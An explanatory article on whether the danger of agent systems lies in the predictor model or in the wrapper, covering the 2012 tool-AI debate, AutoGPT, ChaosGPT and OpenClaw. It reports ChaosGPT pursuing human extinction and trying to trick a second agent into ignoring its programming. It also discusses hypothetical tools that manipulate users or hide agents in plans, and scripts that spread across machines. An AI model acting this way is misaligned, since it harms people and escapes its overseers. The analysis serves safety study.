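# Whether the risk of predictor-plus-planner AI systems lies mainly in the predictor

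## Predictors, planners and what it means for risk to lie in one of them

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. A coding agent, for example, edits files and runs tests until a program works. Engineers can build an agent from a model that makes predictions and a program that uses them to decide what to do. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether safety measures and laws should target the model or the program. Some think that AI that only predicts is much safer than AI that acts, and that society should prefer it. Others reply that such a preference gives little protection, because anyone with a good predictor can turn it into an agent with a short program.

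### The parts of an agent

A predictor is a model that estimates what is true, or what will follow, given its input. Weather models are predictors, and so are large language models, which estimate what text comes next. For systems that act, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the predictor more exactly as a model that takes the history so far and a candidate action, and returns a probability for each possible next observation. Researchers often call this kind of predictor a world model, though Zhu notes that they also use the term for many other things.

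A planner compares possible actions by their predicted results and picks one according to a goal. It may be a few lines of code, a large search program, or a manager with a spreadsheet of forecasts.

The wrapper, also called a scaffold, harness or agent framework, is the program around the model. It sends the model a goal and a description of the situation, carries out the action named in the model's output, adds the result to the description and starts again. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also separates the model from the software around it. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips the model with tools. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* describes this as the leading way to build agents today.

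The wrapper determines the system's affordances, meaning the actions and resources open to it, such as files, money, web access or a command line. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a person who has locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. The same model has almost no affordances when it prints an answer for a single reader, and many when a wrapper connects it to a company's bank account. Tool AI, the subject of a well-known 2012 proposal, has few affordances because it only gives information or advice and leaves every action to a person.

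### The planner as a rule

The textbook planner fits on one line:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $a$ is a possible action and $o$ a possible outcome. The predictor supplies $P(o \mid a)$, the probability of outcome $o$ if the system takes action $a$. The goal supplies $U(o)$, a number for how good that outcome is. For each action, the planner multiplies each outcome's probability by its value and adds up the products. It then picks the action with the highest total, $a^{*}$.

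Suppose a shop must choose one of three advertisements, and a predictor estimates how a typical viewer will respond to each. To get the most sales, the shop sets $U$ to 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise. To get the fewest complaints, it sets $U$ to −1 for a complaint. A saboteur who wants the most complaints sets it to +1.

| Advertisement | Chance of a sale | Chance of a complaint | Total, "most sales" | Total, "fewest complaints" | Total, "most complaints" |
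|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% | 0.30 | −0.20 | **0.20** |
| B | 50% | 10% | **0.50** | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 20% | 1% | 0.20 | **−0.01** | 0.01 |

The rule selects B if the goal is "most sales", C if it is "fewest complaints" and A if it is "most complaints", with the same six predictions each time. A goal can also combine sales and complaints. If the shop considers one complaint as bad as losing $k$ sales, the rule selects B if $k$ is below about 3.3 and C if it is above.

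So the goal is easy to swap. The shop's goal and the saboteur's differ by one minus sign, and the knowledge of how viewers respond, which is the hard part to acquire, is equally useful to both. Something similar has happened in practice. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes a demonstration in which researchers took a generative model for designing medicines and reversed its toxicity score, so that the search rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours the system generated tens of thousands of candidates. The demonstration is good evidence that such a system is easy to redirect, but because nobody synthesised or tested the candidates, it doesn't show how toxic they were.

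The predictor in the example is goal-neutral, meaning that its answers do not depend on which outcomes they bring about. It can still model agents' goals in detail. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) distinguish honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions to influence what happens. A goal-neutral predictor could forecast a swindler's next letter quite accurately without shaping the forecast to help or hinder the swindle.

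### Where real systems depart from the rule

The shop had only three actions to compare, but a robot has a continuum of them at every moment, so its planner has to search. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a predictor estimates, in compressed form, what a robot arm's camera will show after a given movement. The goal is a photograph. The planner samples several hundred movements, gets a prediction for each, and keeps those whose predicted result is closest to the photograph. It then samples again near those movements, and after ten rounds it carries out the movement it has chosen, takes a new camera image and repeats the process. As in the advertisement example, the goal can be changed without retraining, here by supplying a new photograph.

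The search was slow. With 800 samples and ten rounds, each movement took about 8,000 predictions and 16 seconds. With a different predictor, a large video-generation model, a tenth as many samples took four minutes per movement, so picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere took more than an hour. Both times are for searching one step ahead. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten options per step, there are a thousand three-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied two intermediate photographs as well as the final one, so people did much of the long-range planning.

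Search now takes less computation. The usual method tests $N$ candidate plans in each of $I$ rounds and predicts all $H$ steps of each plan, which takes roughly $N \times I \times H$ predictions. *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) predicts only the end point of each plan and needs about $H + N \times I$. With 100 candidates, ten rounds and five steps, that is about 1,000 predictions instead of 5,000. On four small control tasks, the system planned in 11 milliseconds and succeeded 96.5% of the time, against 730 milliseconds and 82% for the earlier planner it was compared with. Part of the improvement, however, comes from a second network that learned from demonstrations to propose a good first plan, so the planner is no longer just a short program.

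A subtler difficulty with $P(o \mid a)$ is that the rule needs the probability of an outcome if the system *takes* an action, but a predictor trained on records of other people's behaviour gives how often the outcome followed when *those people* took it. If the shop had only ever shown advertisement B to loyal customers, B's 50% would be the rate among loyal customers. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an expert trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall, buys or sells accordingly, and always profits. A model trained on the trades and profits, but not the trader's private information, correctly learns that profit follows every trade. When the model is used as an agent, it predicts a profit whatever it does, but profits only half the time.

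Retraining the model on the results of its own actions helps, as Douglas and colleagues prove for a simplified setting and demonstrate in small games. More data of the same kind does not help, because the model already predicts its data as well as anything could. So although a short program is enough to turn a predictor into an agent, making that agent competent may take further training, which changes the predictor.

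Nor do the parts always come apart. Zhu considers a transcript that opens with a goal and then alternates between observations and actions. A language model that learns to predict the next item learns two things at once:

$$p(o', a \mid h, g) = \pi(a \mid h, g)\; p(o' \mid h, a, g)$$

where $h$ is the history, $g$ the goal and $o'$ the next observation. The right-hand factor is a predictor of consequences. The factor $\pi$ is a policy, a rule that goes straight from situation and goal to action. When a wrapper simply carries out whatever action the model writes next, it never computes the sum over outcomes, and most of the planner's work happens inside the model. Training by reward on whole tasks can move still more of it there.

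Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that in one direction the separation has to fail. Take any agent that does well on a wide enough range of goals with several steps. Someone who can observe its choices under different goals can recover from them the probabilities with which its environment changes. If the true probability of some change is $P$, the recovered figure is off by at most

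$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of sub-goals the agent can string together and $\delta$ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. For a fifty-fifty event, an agent with $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$ gives away the probability to within 7.5 percentage points. The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules that the agent observes completely, so it fits a board game better than a city. But it does rule out, for that class of environments, a generally capable agent with no predictor in it. It does not run the other way. Nothing in the proof implies that a good predictor must contain a planner, and the case for prediction-only AI depends on that asymmetry.

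### The two claims

The restriction claim is that if developers deploy AI only to predict, and people decide what to do with the predictions, the risk stays limited. Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue for it on the grounds that dangerous agency needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness together, so removing any one of them would address most ways of losing control of an AI. Their proposal removes goal-directedness and limits affordances to outputting probabilities. Some risk remains, because a user can ask for help with a weapon and then build it by hand, and a published election forecast can influence the election.

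The wrapping claim is that getting around the restriction takes little effort, because once a developer releases a model that only answers questions, someone else can write a loop around it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the same 2025 paper that this is possible. They describe doing it by repeatedly asking the predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers with outside software, and feeding back the results. They propose to address the danger with guardrails (checks that can block an output or action before it takes effect), security around access to the system, and law. The formal safety guarantee in the 2026 paper covers harmful aims that arise inside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues place both human misuse and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor outside its scope.

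Both claims can be true, because the restriction claim is about a system for as long as the restriction holds, and the wrapping claim is about how long it will hold. Evidence that predictors pick up goals during ordinary training, or that advice alone does about as much damage as agents do, would count against the restriction claim. The wrapping claim would look weaker if wrapped predictors performed badly, or if the owners of the best predictors could reliably notice wrapped use and refuse it.

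### Four questions in one

Much of the disagreement survives because "where does the risk lie?" runs together four questions that have separate answers.

One question, about capability, is which component adds the most to the dangerous things a system can do. Researchers can test this by holding one component fixed, improving the other and measuring the difference. Better forecasts of viewers' behaviour would help every goal in the advertisement example, including the saboteur's. A better search would add nothing until there were more advertisements than anyone could check one by one.

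A component can be indispensable and still be available to everybody, so scarcity is a separate question. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agent products, found that nearly all rely on just three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini). This suggests that good predictors are the bottleneck, but the evidence is weakened by the fact that product makers may choose those models for price or convenience and could perhaps switch.

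Risk can also lie in the component where the harm originates, meaning the one that the bad aim or the error comes from. When the saboteur picks advertisement A, the bad aim comes from $U$, and the predictor works correctly. But suppose the predictor had put B's chance of a complaint at 0.5% when the truth was 10%. A shop with the harmless goal "fewest complaints" would choose B and get ten times as many complaints as it would have from C. That harm comes from the predictor, whether the error was accidental or arose because training rewarded predictions that led to sales.

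The last question is which component anyone can govern. NIST's request for information separates controls on the model (such as resistance to planted instructions), controls on the surrounding system (such as monitoring or limits on tools and data) and human oversight (such as approval of consequential actions). How far each one reaches depends on who holds the components. A hosted model runs on its owner's computers and users reach it only through a service, so the owner can monitor requests and cut off access. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, and no one can recall the copies.

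A hypothetical case shows how the four answers can differ. A swindler downloads an open-weight model, writes a wrapper in an afternoon, gives the system the goal of extracting payments from pensioners, and connects it to an email account and a bank account. The dangerous capability, fluent and well-aimed persuasion, is in the predictor. The scarce component is an affordance, a bank account that passes identity checks, since the predictor and wrapper are both easy to obtain. The harmful aim comes from the swindler, who supplies it through the goal. The bank and the email provider are best placed to intervene, although they control neither the model nor the wrapper. If the model were instead a hosted one that no free model could match, the predictor would be the scarce component and its owner could shut the operation down, but the capability would still be in the predictor and the aim would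 still come from the swindler.

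## The 2012 proposal to build tools instead of agents

Karnofsky (2012) made the best-known early case for the restriction claim in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that people kept asking to assess the Singularity Institute, a small charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. The institute expected such an AI to maximise a utility function (a score for how good each outcome is, like $U$ in the planner's rule) and wanted to learn how to write one that would be good for humanity. Even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the function and found no fault, Karnofsky put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them out and correct them.

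His alternative was an AI that works like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program has no score that goes up when the driver follows the route, so it has no incentive to trick anyone.

Karnofsky had worked out the idea the year before in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, discuss a program that runs roughly like this:

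```
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    value   = score(outcome, user_goal)
    keep the action with the highest value so far
report(best_action)
```

A programmer can turn the tool into an agent by replacing `report` with `execute`. Karnofsky regarded this as a point in the tool's favour. He believed that in nearly all modern software, programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, and so can choose the version that reports.

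The 2012 tool therefore contains a planner as well as a predictor. The `score` line holds a goal and the loop picks the action that serves it best, so the tool lacks only the means to carry the action out. Scientist AI, the later design by Bengio and colleagues, removes the goal too. Much of the trouble critics found with tools comes from the planner Karnofsky left in.

He answered several objections. If a tool might do harm while gathering data, its designers could fix the data set in advance and have the tool recommend what else to collect. People could drop some of the approvals once a step had proved reliable. A tool that improves its own code could stop after a set number of rounds. A rival who builds an agent to get ahead of others would probably ignore any theory of safe goals, so the remedy is security that stops people from launching unsafe agents. This last answer is a major concession,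 because it makes the safety of tools depend on controlling people who would rather have agents.

### How much Karnofsky had already conceded

The 2011 emails contain an early version of the wrapping claim. Tallinn pointed out that someone could connect the predictor to a "trivial 'master' program" that keeps asking what data to send over the internet in order to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends it. Karnofsky replied that turning the tool into an agent would "probably though not definitely" be that easy. His reservation was that a program that can only send data might achieve less than an able-bodied person with plenty of money. He agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about the person using it, because a predictor that good would help its owner get whatever the owner wanted, including control of the world.

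Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed less about whether people could turn a tool into an agent than about whether they would. Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, and he thought no reasonable person would find that easy or tempting. This judgement now looks mistaken, because companies sell rides in driverless cars and hobbyists have been publicly turning language models into agents since AutoGPT appeared in 2023.

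### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied later in 2012. He conceded that a tool might turn out to be the best design, but objected that each line of the program hides a hard problem and that deleting `execute` solves none of them.

One problem is that a general planner can't loop through every possible action and score it, so what it finds will depend both on the goal and on which ideas its search reaches easily. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took about thirty years to show that twenty moves are always enough to solve it, and they did so by inventing new mathematics and new programs. A tool that plans better than people do would have to be able to do that kind of research, which would make it much stranger than a route finder.

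Reporting a plan in a form people can check is also hard. If you ask a chess computer why it recommends a pawn move, the true answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence as a cancer cure, people may have no way to confirm that the protein folds as predicted. The user then has to take the plan on trust, so their approval adds little safety.

Engineers might try to fix this by scoring the report too, so that the tool looks for the explanation that leaves the user best informed. But then the tool chooses its words by their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool answers that death is near and certain. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the forecast accurate and ends the disease at no cost.

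This example counts against the restriction claim itself, because nobody in it has wrapped the tool in anything. But it applies only to a tool that chooses its wording based on the results it predicts. Google Maps doesn't do that, and neither would a goal-neutral predictor.

Karnofsky responded that good interfaces had often made complicated software understandable. Yudkowsky cited the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to work out why it made a given prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its developers did have ways to work this out and had used them to improve the entry. He found it plausible that advanced AI would need a substantially different approach from ordinary software, but he was unclear about what differences the institute expected.

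Yudkowsky also denied that software's normal job is to give advice. A computer reallocates memory without the user's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People forget about these programs and notice the ones that require their approval.

### Whether "tool" and "agent" mark a real difference

Readers discussed this question in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One summarized the institute's position as "any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent" and asked for a proof. A respondent from the institute's side rejected the slogan and granted that there might be some difference in safety, but argued more narrowly that a very capable system with the wrong mathematics will fail in much the same way whatever its designers call it, and that the mathematics of a tool is not much easier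 to get right.

Other comments were about what people do with tools once they have them. A system administrator described a habit of writing a program to answer a question, then letting it act on its answers with as little human input as possible once they proved reliable. Another reader predicted that a stock-picking adviser would lose to automated traders that act within milliseconds. Someone objected that human traders still make money. The reply was that only machines did the fastest trading, while people with software still dominated slower trading, though their share of it was probably shrinking. Gwern Branwen later wrote an essay on this sort of competitive pressure.

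On this evidence, tools and agents differ mostly in how people use them. With a tool, someone reads the plan before it is carried out. That protection lasts as long as that person has time to read the plan, understands it and is willing to accept the delay.

### Plans that contain an agent

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool may itself recommend being turned into an agent. A user asks the tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the user's resources. The best plans make the most of those resources, which include the tool itself, and the tool is uniquely good at what it does. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to let the tool pursue the goal as an agent. The plan might do this indirectly, by copying the tool's software into another system or by getting people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

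The advertising shop described earlier shows that this argument doesn't require a system that wants anything. Advertisement B sells to 50% of viewers and A to 30%. Suppose half the viewers are young and half are old. B sells to 30% of the young and 70% of the old, while A sells to 60% of the young and none of the old. A system that picks an advertisement for each viewer on arrival would show A to the young and B to the old, and sell to 65%. Once "let the system choose" is on the list of possible actions, the planner's rule ranks it first, at 0.65 against 0.50 for B.

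The option must be on the list, and a designer could leave it off. One reader of Armstrong's post objected similarly that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop will not turn into an agent. The reply was that a tool told to "suggest a plan and stop" could still suggest a plan that creates an agent. This is correct, but a person still has to adopt the plan. Armstrong adds that a tool with the wrong preferences might conceal what its plan would do, but his premises are not enough to show this. A program that ranks a plan first gains nothing when somebody adopts it, unless the program also scores its reports by their effects, as the tool that answered the patient did.

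*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) tells a story about a language model with no explicit loop over actions and no `score` line. The model has no wants, keeps no memory between calls, and does the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought per call. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model writes a shell script, a short program made of operating-system commands. The script prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code it returns.

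The model has written a wrapper for itself. It could do this without a hidden plan because it had learned that language models can write simple programs and that a helpful expert might suggest using one.

In the story, the owner reads the script and decides not to run it. If the owner had run it, it might have crashed. (As printed, the script misspells one of its own variables, so each request for code would leave out the idea the code was supposed to carry out.) It might have placed many unwanted orders. Or one of its calls might have produced a better-coordinated version of the script, which produced a better one still, and so on until many programs were pursuing paperclips on every machine they could reach.

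In the argument behind the story, training makes the model good at finding answers that work, and for many goals, programs that act on the world work very well. A strong enough predictor will therefore sometimes give its user an agent, even though the predictor has no goal of its own. *Optimality is the tiger* concludes that the danger lies in the strength of the optimisation, meaning how well the answers bring about the result. The agent that carries out the answers can be a few clumsy scripts. If the owner forbids the model to call itself, it proposes calling a different model. If the owner asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the advice may include a design for self-replicating machines that could kill everyone if somebody sent them the wrong instructions.

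A critic objected in the comments that agency and optimisation power are not independent. People have to keep thinking while they carry out a plan, the critic argued, so it is misleading to assume that all the intelligence goes into the plan and that agency only sets it in motion. The critic said that an answering machine and an agent might differ by one line of code in some theoretical limit, but that this limit is a confusing guide to realistic systems. The reply was that the script does produce its steps as it goes along, and that naming the next step well is still different from carrying it out.

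The reply seems right about how the loop works. A wrapper consults the model again before each step, so the thinking that an agent does while acting can happen during those consultations. A given predictor may still be bad at that thinking, as the expert-trader example showed. The critic also complained that the post reads more like a story than an argument. That is fair for the passage in which the scripts multiply, because it doesn't show that each script would be better than the last.

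### The planning overhang, and the case for predictors anyway

According to the planning overhang argument, it could backfire if governments restricted agents because they are the dangerous part and encouraged everyone to use predictors. Language models are getting better at planning and forecasting without pursuing goals of their own. People will build competent goal-directed agents sooner or later, because machine-learning researchers love making things, and those agents will be able to consult the best planners in existence from their first day. Without such planners, early agents would have about as much influence as an unimportant person who plans badly, and society could learn from their mistakes. So the better predictors become before agents arrive, the more dangerous the first agents will be.

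This leads to some odd recommendations, such as speeding up work on agents while slowing down work on planners, and being wary of safety research that makes predictors more reliable. If a technique raises a model's planning from slightly below human level to slightly above, people gain little because they could already plan at human level, but an agent with no other source of good plans gains a great deal.

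The overhang argument's weak premise is that predictors will improve for a long time before anyone makes agents out of them. Agents are already in wide use, and they gain the planning ability of each new public model almost at once. The argument would matter more if a ban on agents held for years and then failed, or if a company kept a much stronger predictor to itself.

There is also a good case for predictors even if people will wrap them to make agents. On this view, a predictor is vastly safer than a system that pursues goals, and an agent with a predictor at its core is easier to align (to get to do what people intend) than any other realistic kind of advanced agent. A language model has goals only in the sense that it sometimes writes as a character who has them, and those goals should have little influence on its predictions overall. The whole system's goal is set in the wrapper, often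 as ordinary text that people can read and change. A commenter on Karnofsky's post added that the designers of a tool can get feedback by looking at many of its plans before anything happens, whereas the designers of a powerful agent may get only one chance.

However, the claim about characters depends on nobody prompting the model in a way that keeps it playing one character for a whole task. A wrapper that runs an agent for days may do almost exactly that by sending the model the same role and goal at every step. Easy alignment also doesn't protect anyone from a user with bad aims, who can swap the goal as easily as the saboteur in the advertisement example.

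### How strong the predictor has to be

Some of these arguments apply to models in use today, and others apply only to far more capable predictors. Several have a mild and an extreme version, which the table lists separately.

| Argument | Predictor it needs | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn's master program, with an everyday harmful goal such as fraud | A present one | Write the loop and supply the goal |
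| Tallinn's master program, removing the oxygen from the air | Far beyond present ones | Write the loop and supply the goal |
| Yudkowsky's plan that nobody can check | Better than people in one field, as chess programs already are | Follow the plan |
| Yudkowsky's fatal answer to the patient | One that foresees an individual's reaction and picks its words accordingly | Believe the answer |
| Armstrong's tool, openly recommending "let the system choose" | A present one | Accept the recommendation |
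| Armstrong's tool, hiding an agent inside a plan | Far beyond present ones, and with a stake in the result | Adopt the plan without understanding it |
| The paperclip script | A present one | Run the script |
| The paperclip script, growing out of control | Far beyond present ones | Run the script |
| The planning overhang | A better planner than agents would otherwise have | Build an agent |

*Optimality is the tiger* explicitly assumes a model with better intuition than any human who has ever lived. A present model can easily write a script of that length, but the story relies on the stronger model to get from there to programs that take over a network and improve themselves.

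When a present predictor is enough to cause harm, the harm always depends on a person writing a loop, running some code or accepting a recommendation. It is also limited by what the predictor can do and what the person has connected it to. Such harm can still be serious, as in the case of the swindler with the downloaded model. This is enough to establish the wrapping claim, but not that wrapping a present model leads to catastrophe.

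There are fewer arguments against an unwrapped predictor. A designer can avoid the patient's case by never letting the system choose its words for their effect. Yudkowsky's uncheckable plan is harder to avoid, because people want a planner that is better than they are for the problems they could not solve themselves. Some answers to such problems are easy to check, such as a solution to a Rubik's Cube, but when people can't check the answer, the person who was supposed to make the tool safe is only passing its instructions along.

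## AutoGPT in 2023 and OpenClaw in 2026

Tallinn's "master program", a loop that repeatedly queries a predictor for the next action and then carries it out, became available for anyone to download in spring 2023. On 30 March, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a free program that runs such a loop around OpenAI's language models. It quickly became the top trending project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but it rarely finished anything difficult. OpenClaw, a free wrapper that another programmer began as a weekend project, went viral in January 2026. It did complete tasks, and the Chinese government and many companies have since restricted its use.

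### AutoGPT's loop, step by step

Grootendorst, in *Decoding Auto-GPT*, explains the loop with the example of a user who wants a recipe for vegan chocolate.

1. The user types the goal. AutoGPT passes it to GPT-4 and asks for a name and five sub-goals, and GPT-4 returns a description of an agent named RecipeGPT.
2. AutoGPT assembles a prompt. It contains the name and goals, the commands the model may use, some constraints, an example of a valid answer, and a summary of events so far, which at the start is just "I was created". The prompt ends by asking which command to use next.
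3. GPT-4 answers in a fixed format, with fields for thoughts, reasoning, a plan, criticism and one command. Here the command is a web search for popular recipes.
4. Ordinary code reads the command, runs the search and saves the text of the page to a file.
5. AutoGPT stores the prompt and the result in a database, in a numerical form that makes it easy to find passages with similar meanings.
6. It retrieves the past steps from the database, has GPT-4 summarise them, and puts the summary into the next prompt. The loop then repeats from step 2 until the agent reaches its goal or the user interrupts it.

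AutoGPT prompts GPT-4 for one command and runs it without comparing alternatives, so GPT-4 does the planning. AutoGPT adds a memory, a format and some tools. The tools matter a lot, and Grootendorst doubts that a model with only web search should be called autonomous.

The project page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, advertises a program that pursues "whatever goal you set", but by default AutoGPT was close to a tool in Karnofsky's sense. According to an early copy of the instructions, *Auto-GPT*, the user had to type a short phrase after each action to let the program continue. An optional "continuous mode" removed this step, and the instructions warned that it was "potentially dangerous" and might make the program run forever. Turning it on had the same effect as replacing `report` with `execute` in the 2011 pseudocode.

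### ChaosGPT

Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* reported that on 5 April, six days after AutoGPT's release, someone posted a video of a copy named ChaosGPT. Its user had given it five goals: wipe out humanity, take over the world, spread chaos, control people by manipulating them, and live forever. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, ChaosGPT ran in continuous mode on GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4. It could browse the web, read and save files, run code and talk to other GPT agents.

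Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reports that ChaosGPT next searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. The model then proposed tweeting about the bomb to attract people interested in such weapons. Later it started a second agent, which also ran on GPT-3.5, to do more research. The second agent answered that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to trick it into ignoring its programming, failed, and went back to searching Google. When Vice published its article, ChaosGPT's only effect on the outside world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

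The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* said ChaosGPT failed because it lacked both the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous weapons. The lack of intelligence probably limited it more. A skilled criminal with web access and a computer that runs code can do considerable damage, though nothing close to destroying humanity, and ChaosGPT did none. The newsletter also warned that if someone builds an AI capable of severe harm, it takes only one person to ask for that harm. ChaosGPT supports that part of the wrapping claim well, since within a week someone had set a harmful goal, even if only as a joke, using a few lines of text.

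If The Decoder was right about the model, GPT-3.5 played the villain when prompted as the first agent and refused to help the villain when prompted as the second. The most likely reason is that AutoGPT repeated the villain's name and goals in every prompt to the first agent, although one video isn't enough to confirm this. If so, AutoGPT kept the model in character for as long as it ran, and the case for wrapped predictors rested on the assumption that nobody would do that.

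### Why AutoGPT usually failed

Most people gave AutoGPT harmless goals, such as market research or a simple piece of software, and it often failed at those as well. It invented facts and got stuck repeating sub-tasks it had already done. Developers attributed the repetition to poor memory. GPT-4 could take in only a few thousand words at a time, so later prompts depended on summaries, and if a summary left out a search, the prompt contained no record of it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, likewise blamed the prompt's limited length for agents going "off the rails".

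*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) found similar faults in other agents based on GPT-4. These agents could break a task into parts, operate a cloud service from the command line and correct some of their errors, but they often made mistakes, such as trying invalid commands. The evaluators needed a rule to end a run when an agent kept repeating nearly the same command.

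Such mistakes add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, it will finish a 20-step task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 82% of the time. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a moderately better model can turn a useless loop into a useful one. Each failed step also cost money. AutoGPT sent a new prompt at every step, and GPT-4's lowest price was $0.03 per thousand tokens of input (about 750 words) and $0.06 per thousand tokens of output.

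In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, Yang, Yue and He (2023) ran an AutoGPT loop with four different models to test how much the results depended on the model. The agent played 134 text-based household games, with instructions such as to heat a mug and put it on the countertop. It also handled 50 shopping requests in a simulated shop with more than a million Amazon products, where it had to buy an item that matched the request in every respect, including options and price.

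| Model in the AutoGPT loop | Household games won | Correct purchases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48.5% | 24% |
| Claude (a 2023 version) | 8.2% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.5% | 12% |
| Vicuna (an open-weight model) | 0% | 0% |

Vicuna could not produce answers in the format the loop needed for shopping. Claude and GPT-3.5 ended most of the household games as if they had completed the task, but were right only about a tenth of the time.

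In the household games, changing the model but not the wrapper made a sixfold difference. The shopping results are weaker evidence, because GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by only six purchases out of 50. Changing the wrapper made about as much difference in shopping, where GPT-3.5 rose from 12% to 23% when Yang and colleagues added suggestions from small models trained for the task. But the small models scored about the same without GPT-3.5, so the gain may have come from a better predictor of what to buy rather than from the loop. Similar help in the household games lowered GPT-3.5's score to 3%.

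### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published OpenClaw in November 2025. It went through several names, including Clawdbot, which he dropped in January 2026 after Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, complained that the name was too close to its trademark.

Scientific American's *OpenClaw* points out that the program "isn't a new AI model". It runs on the user's computer, often day and night, and the user writes to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal. Its cycle is much the same as AutoGPT's. According to OpenClaw's *Agent Loop*, the program receives a message, assembles the context, sends that to the model, runs the tools named in the model's output, replies and saves the state of the session.

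The core of the loop is small. Ronacher (2026) explains in *Pi* that OpenClaw is built on Pi, a small coding agent by the programmer Mario Zechner. Zechner (2025) describes how it works in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*. Pi sends the conversation to the model, runs any tools the model calls, adds the results to the conversation and repeats until the model responds without calling a tool. There is no limit on the number of steps. The model has four tools, for reading files, writing files, editing files and running commands. The standing instructions and tool descriptions together take up less than 1,000 tokens.

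The command tool makes the other three almost unnecessary, because it lets an agent do most of what its owner can do on the computer, including installing new software. Users who want a second agent can ask Pi to start a copy of itself from the command line, which is roughly what the script in *Optimality is the tiger* did. Ronacher has Pi write its own extensions. He describes OpenClaw as Pi without its screen, connected to your chat.

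OpenClaw adds "skills", which are folders of instructions for particular tasks. Users can write them or download them from a public marketplace, ClawHub. OpenClaw can also run jobs on a schedule, so the agent sometimes acts when nobody has sent it a message.

Users choose which model serves as OpenClaw's predictor, and they can replace it by changing a setting. OpenClaw works with Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, the Chinese DeepSeek models and others, and people can also run a model locally. Pi can pass a conversation from one company's model to another's halfway through.

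Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, trace the program's growth through GitHub stars, a kind of public bookmark. OpenClaw gained 60,000 stars in the four days after it took its present name. On 3 March 2026 it passed React, a popular library for building websites, to become the most-starred software project, and by late April it had more than 360,000 stars. Part of the growth came from China, where traffic rose about fifteenfold in a month. A star takes one click, so these numbers are better evidence of curiosity than of use. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, an announcement on the project's website, acknowledged in September that organisations had still deployed few agents of this kind.

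People who did use OpenClaw got the sort of help AutoGPT's users had hoped for in 2023. It sent emails, summarised their inboxes, managed calendars and checked them in for flights. When Scientific American's reporter forwarded some voice memos and asked for transcripts, OpenClaw found transcription software on GitHub, installed it and saved the transcripts to the desktop. The reporter then told it to set up whatever it needed to make phone calls. As the reporter was finishing the article, the phone rang, and a slightly robotic voice introduced itself as the assistant.

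### Harms that came from access

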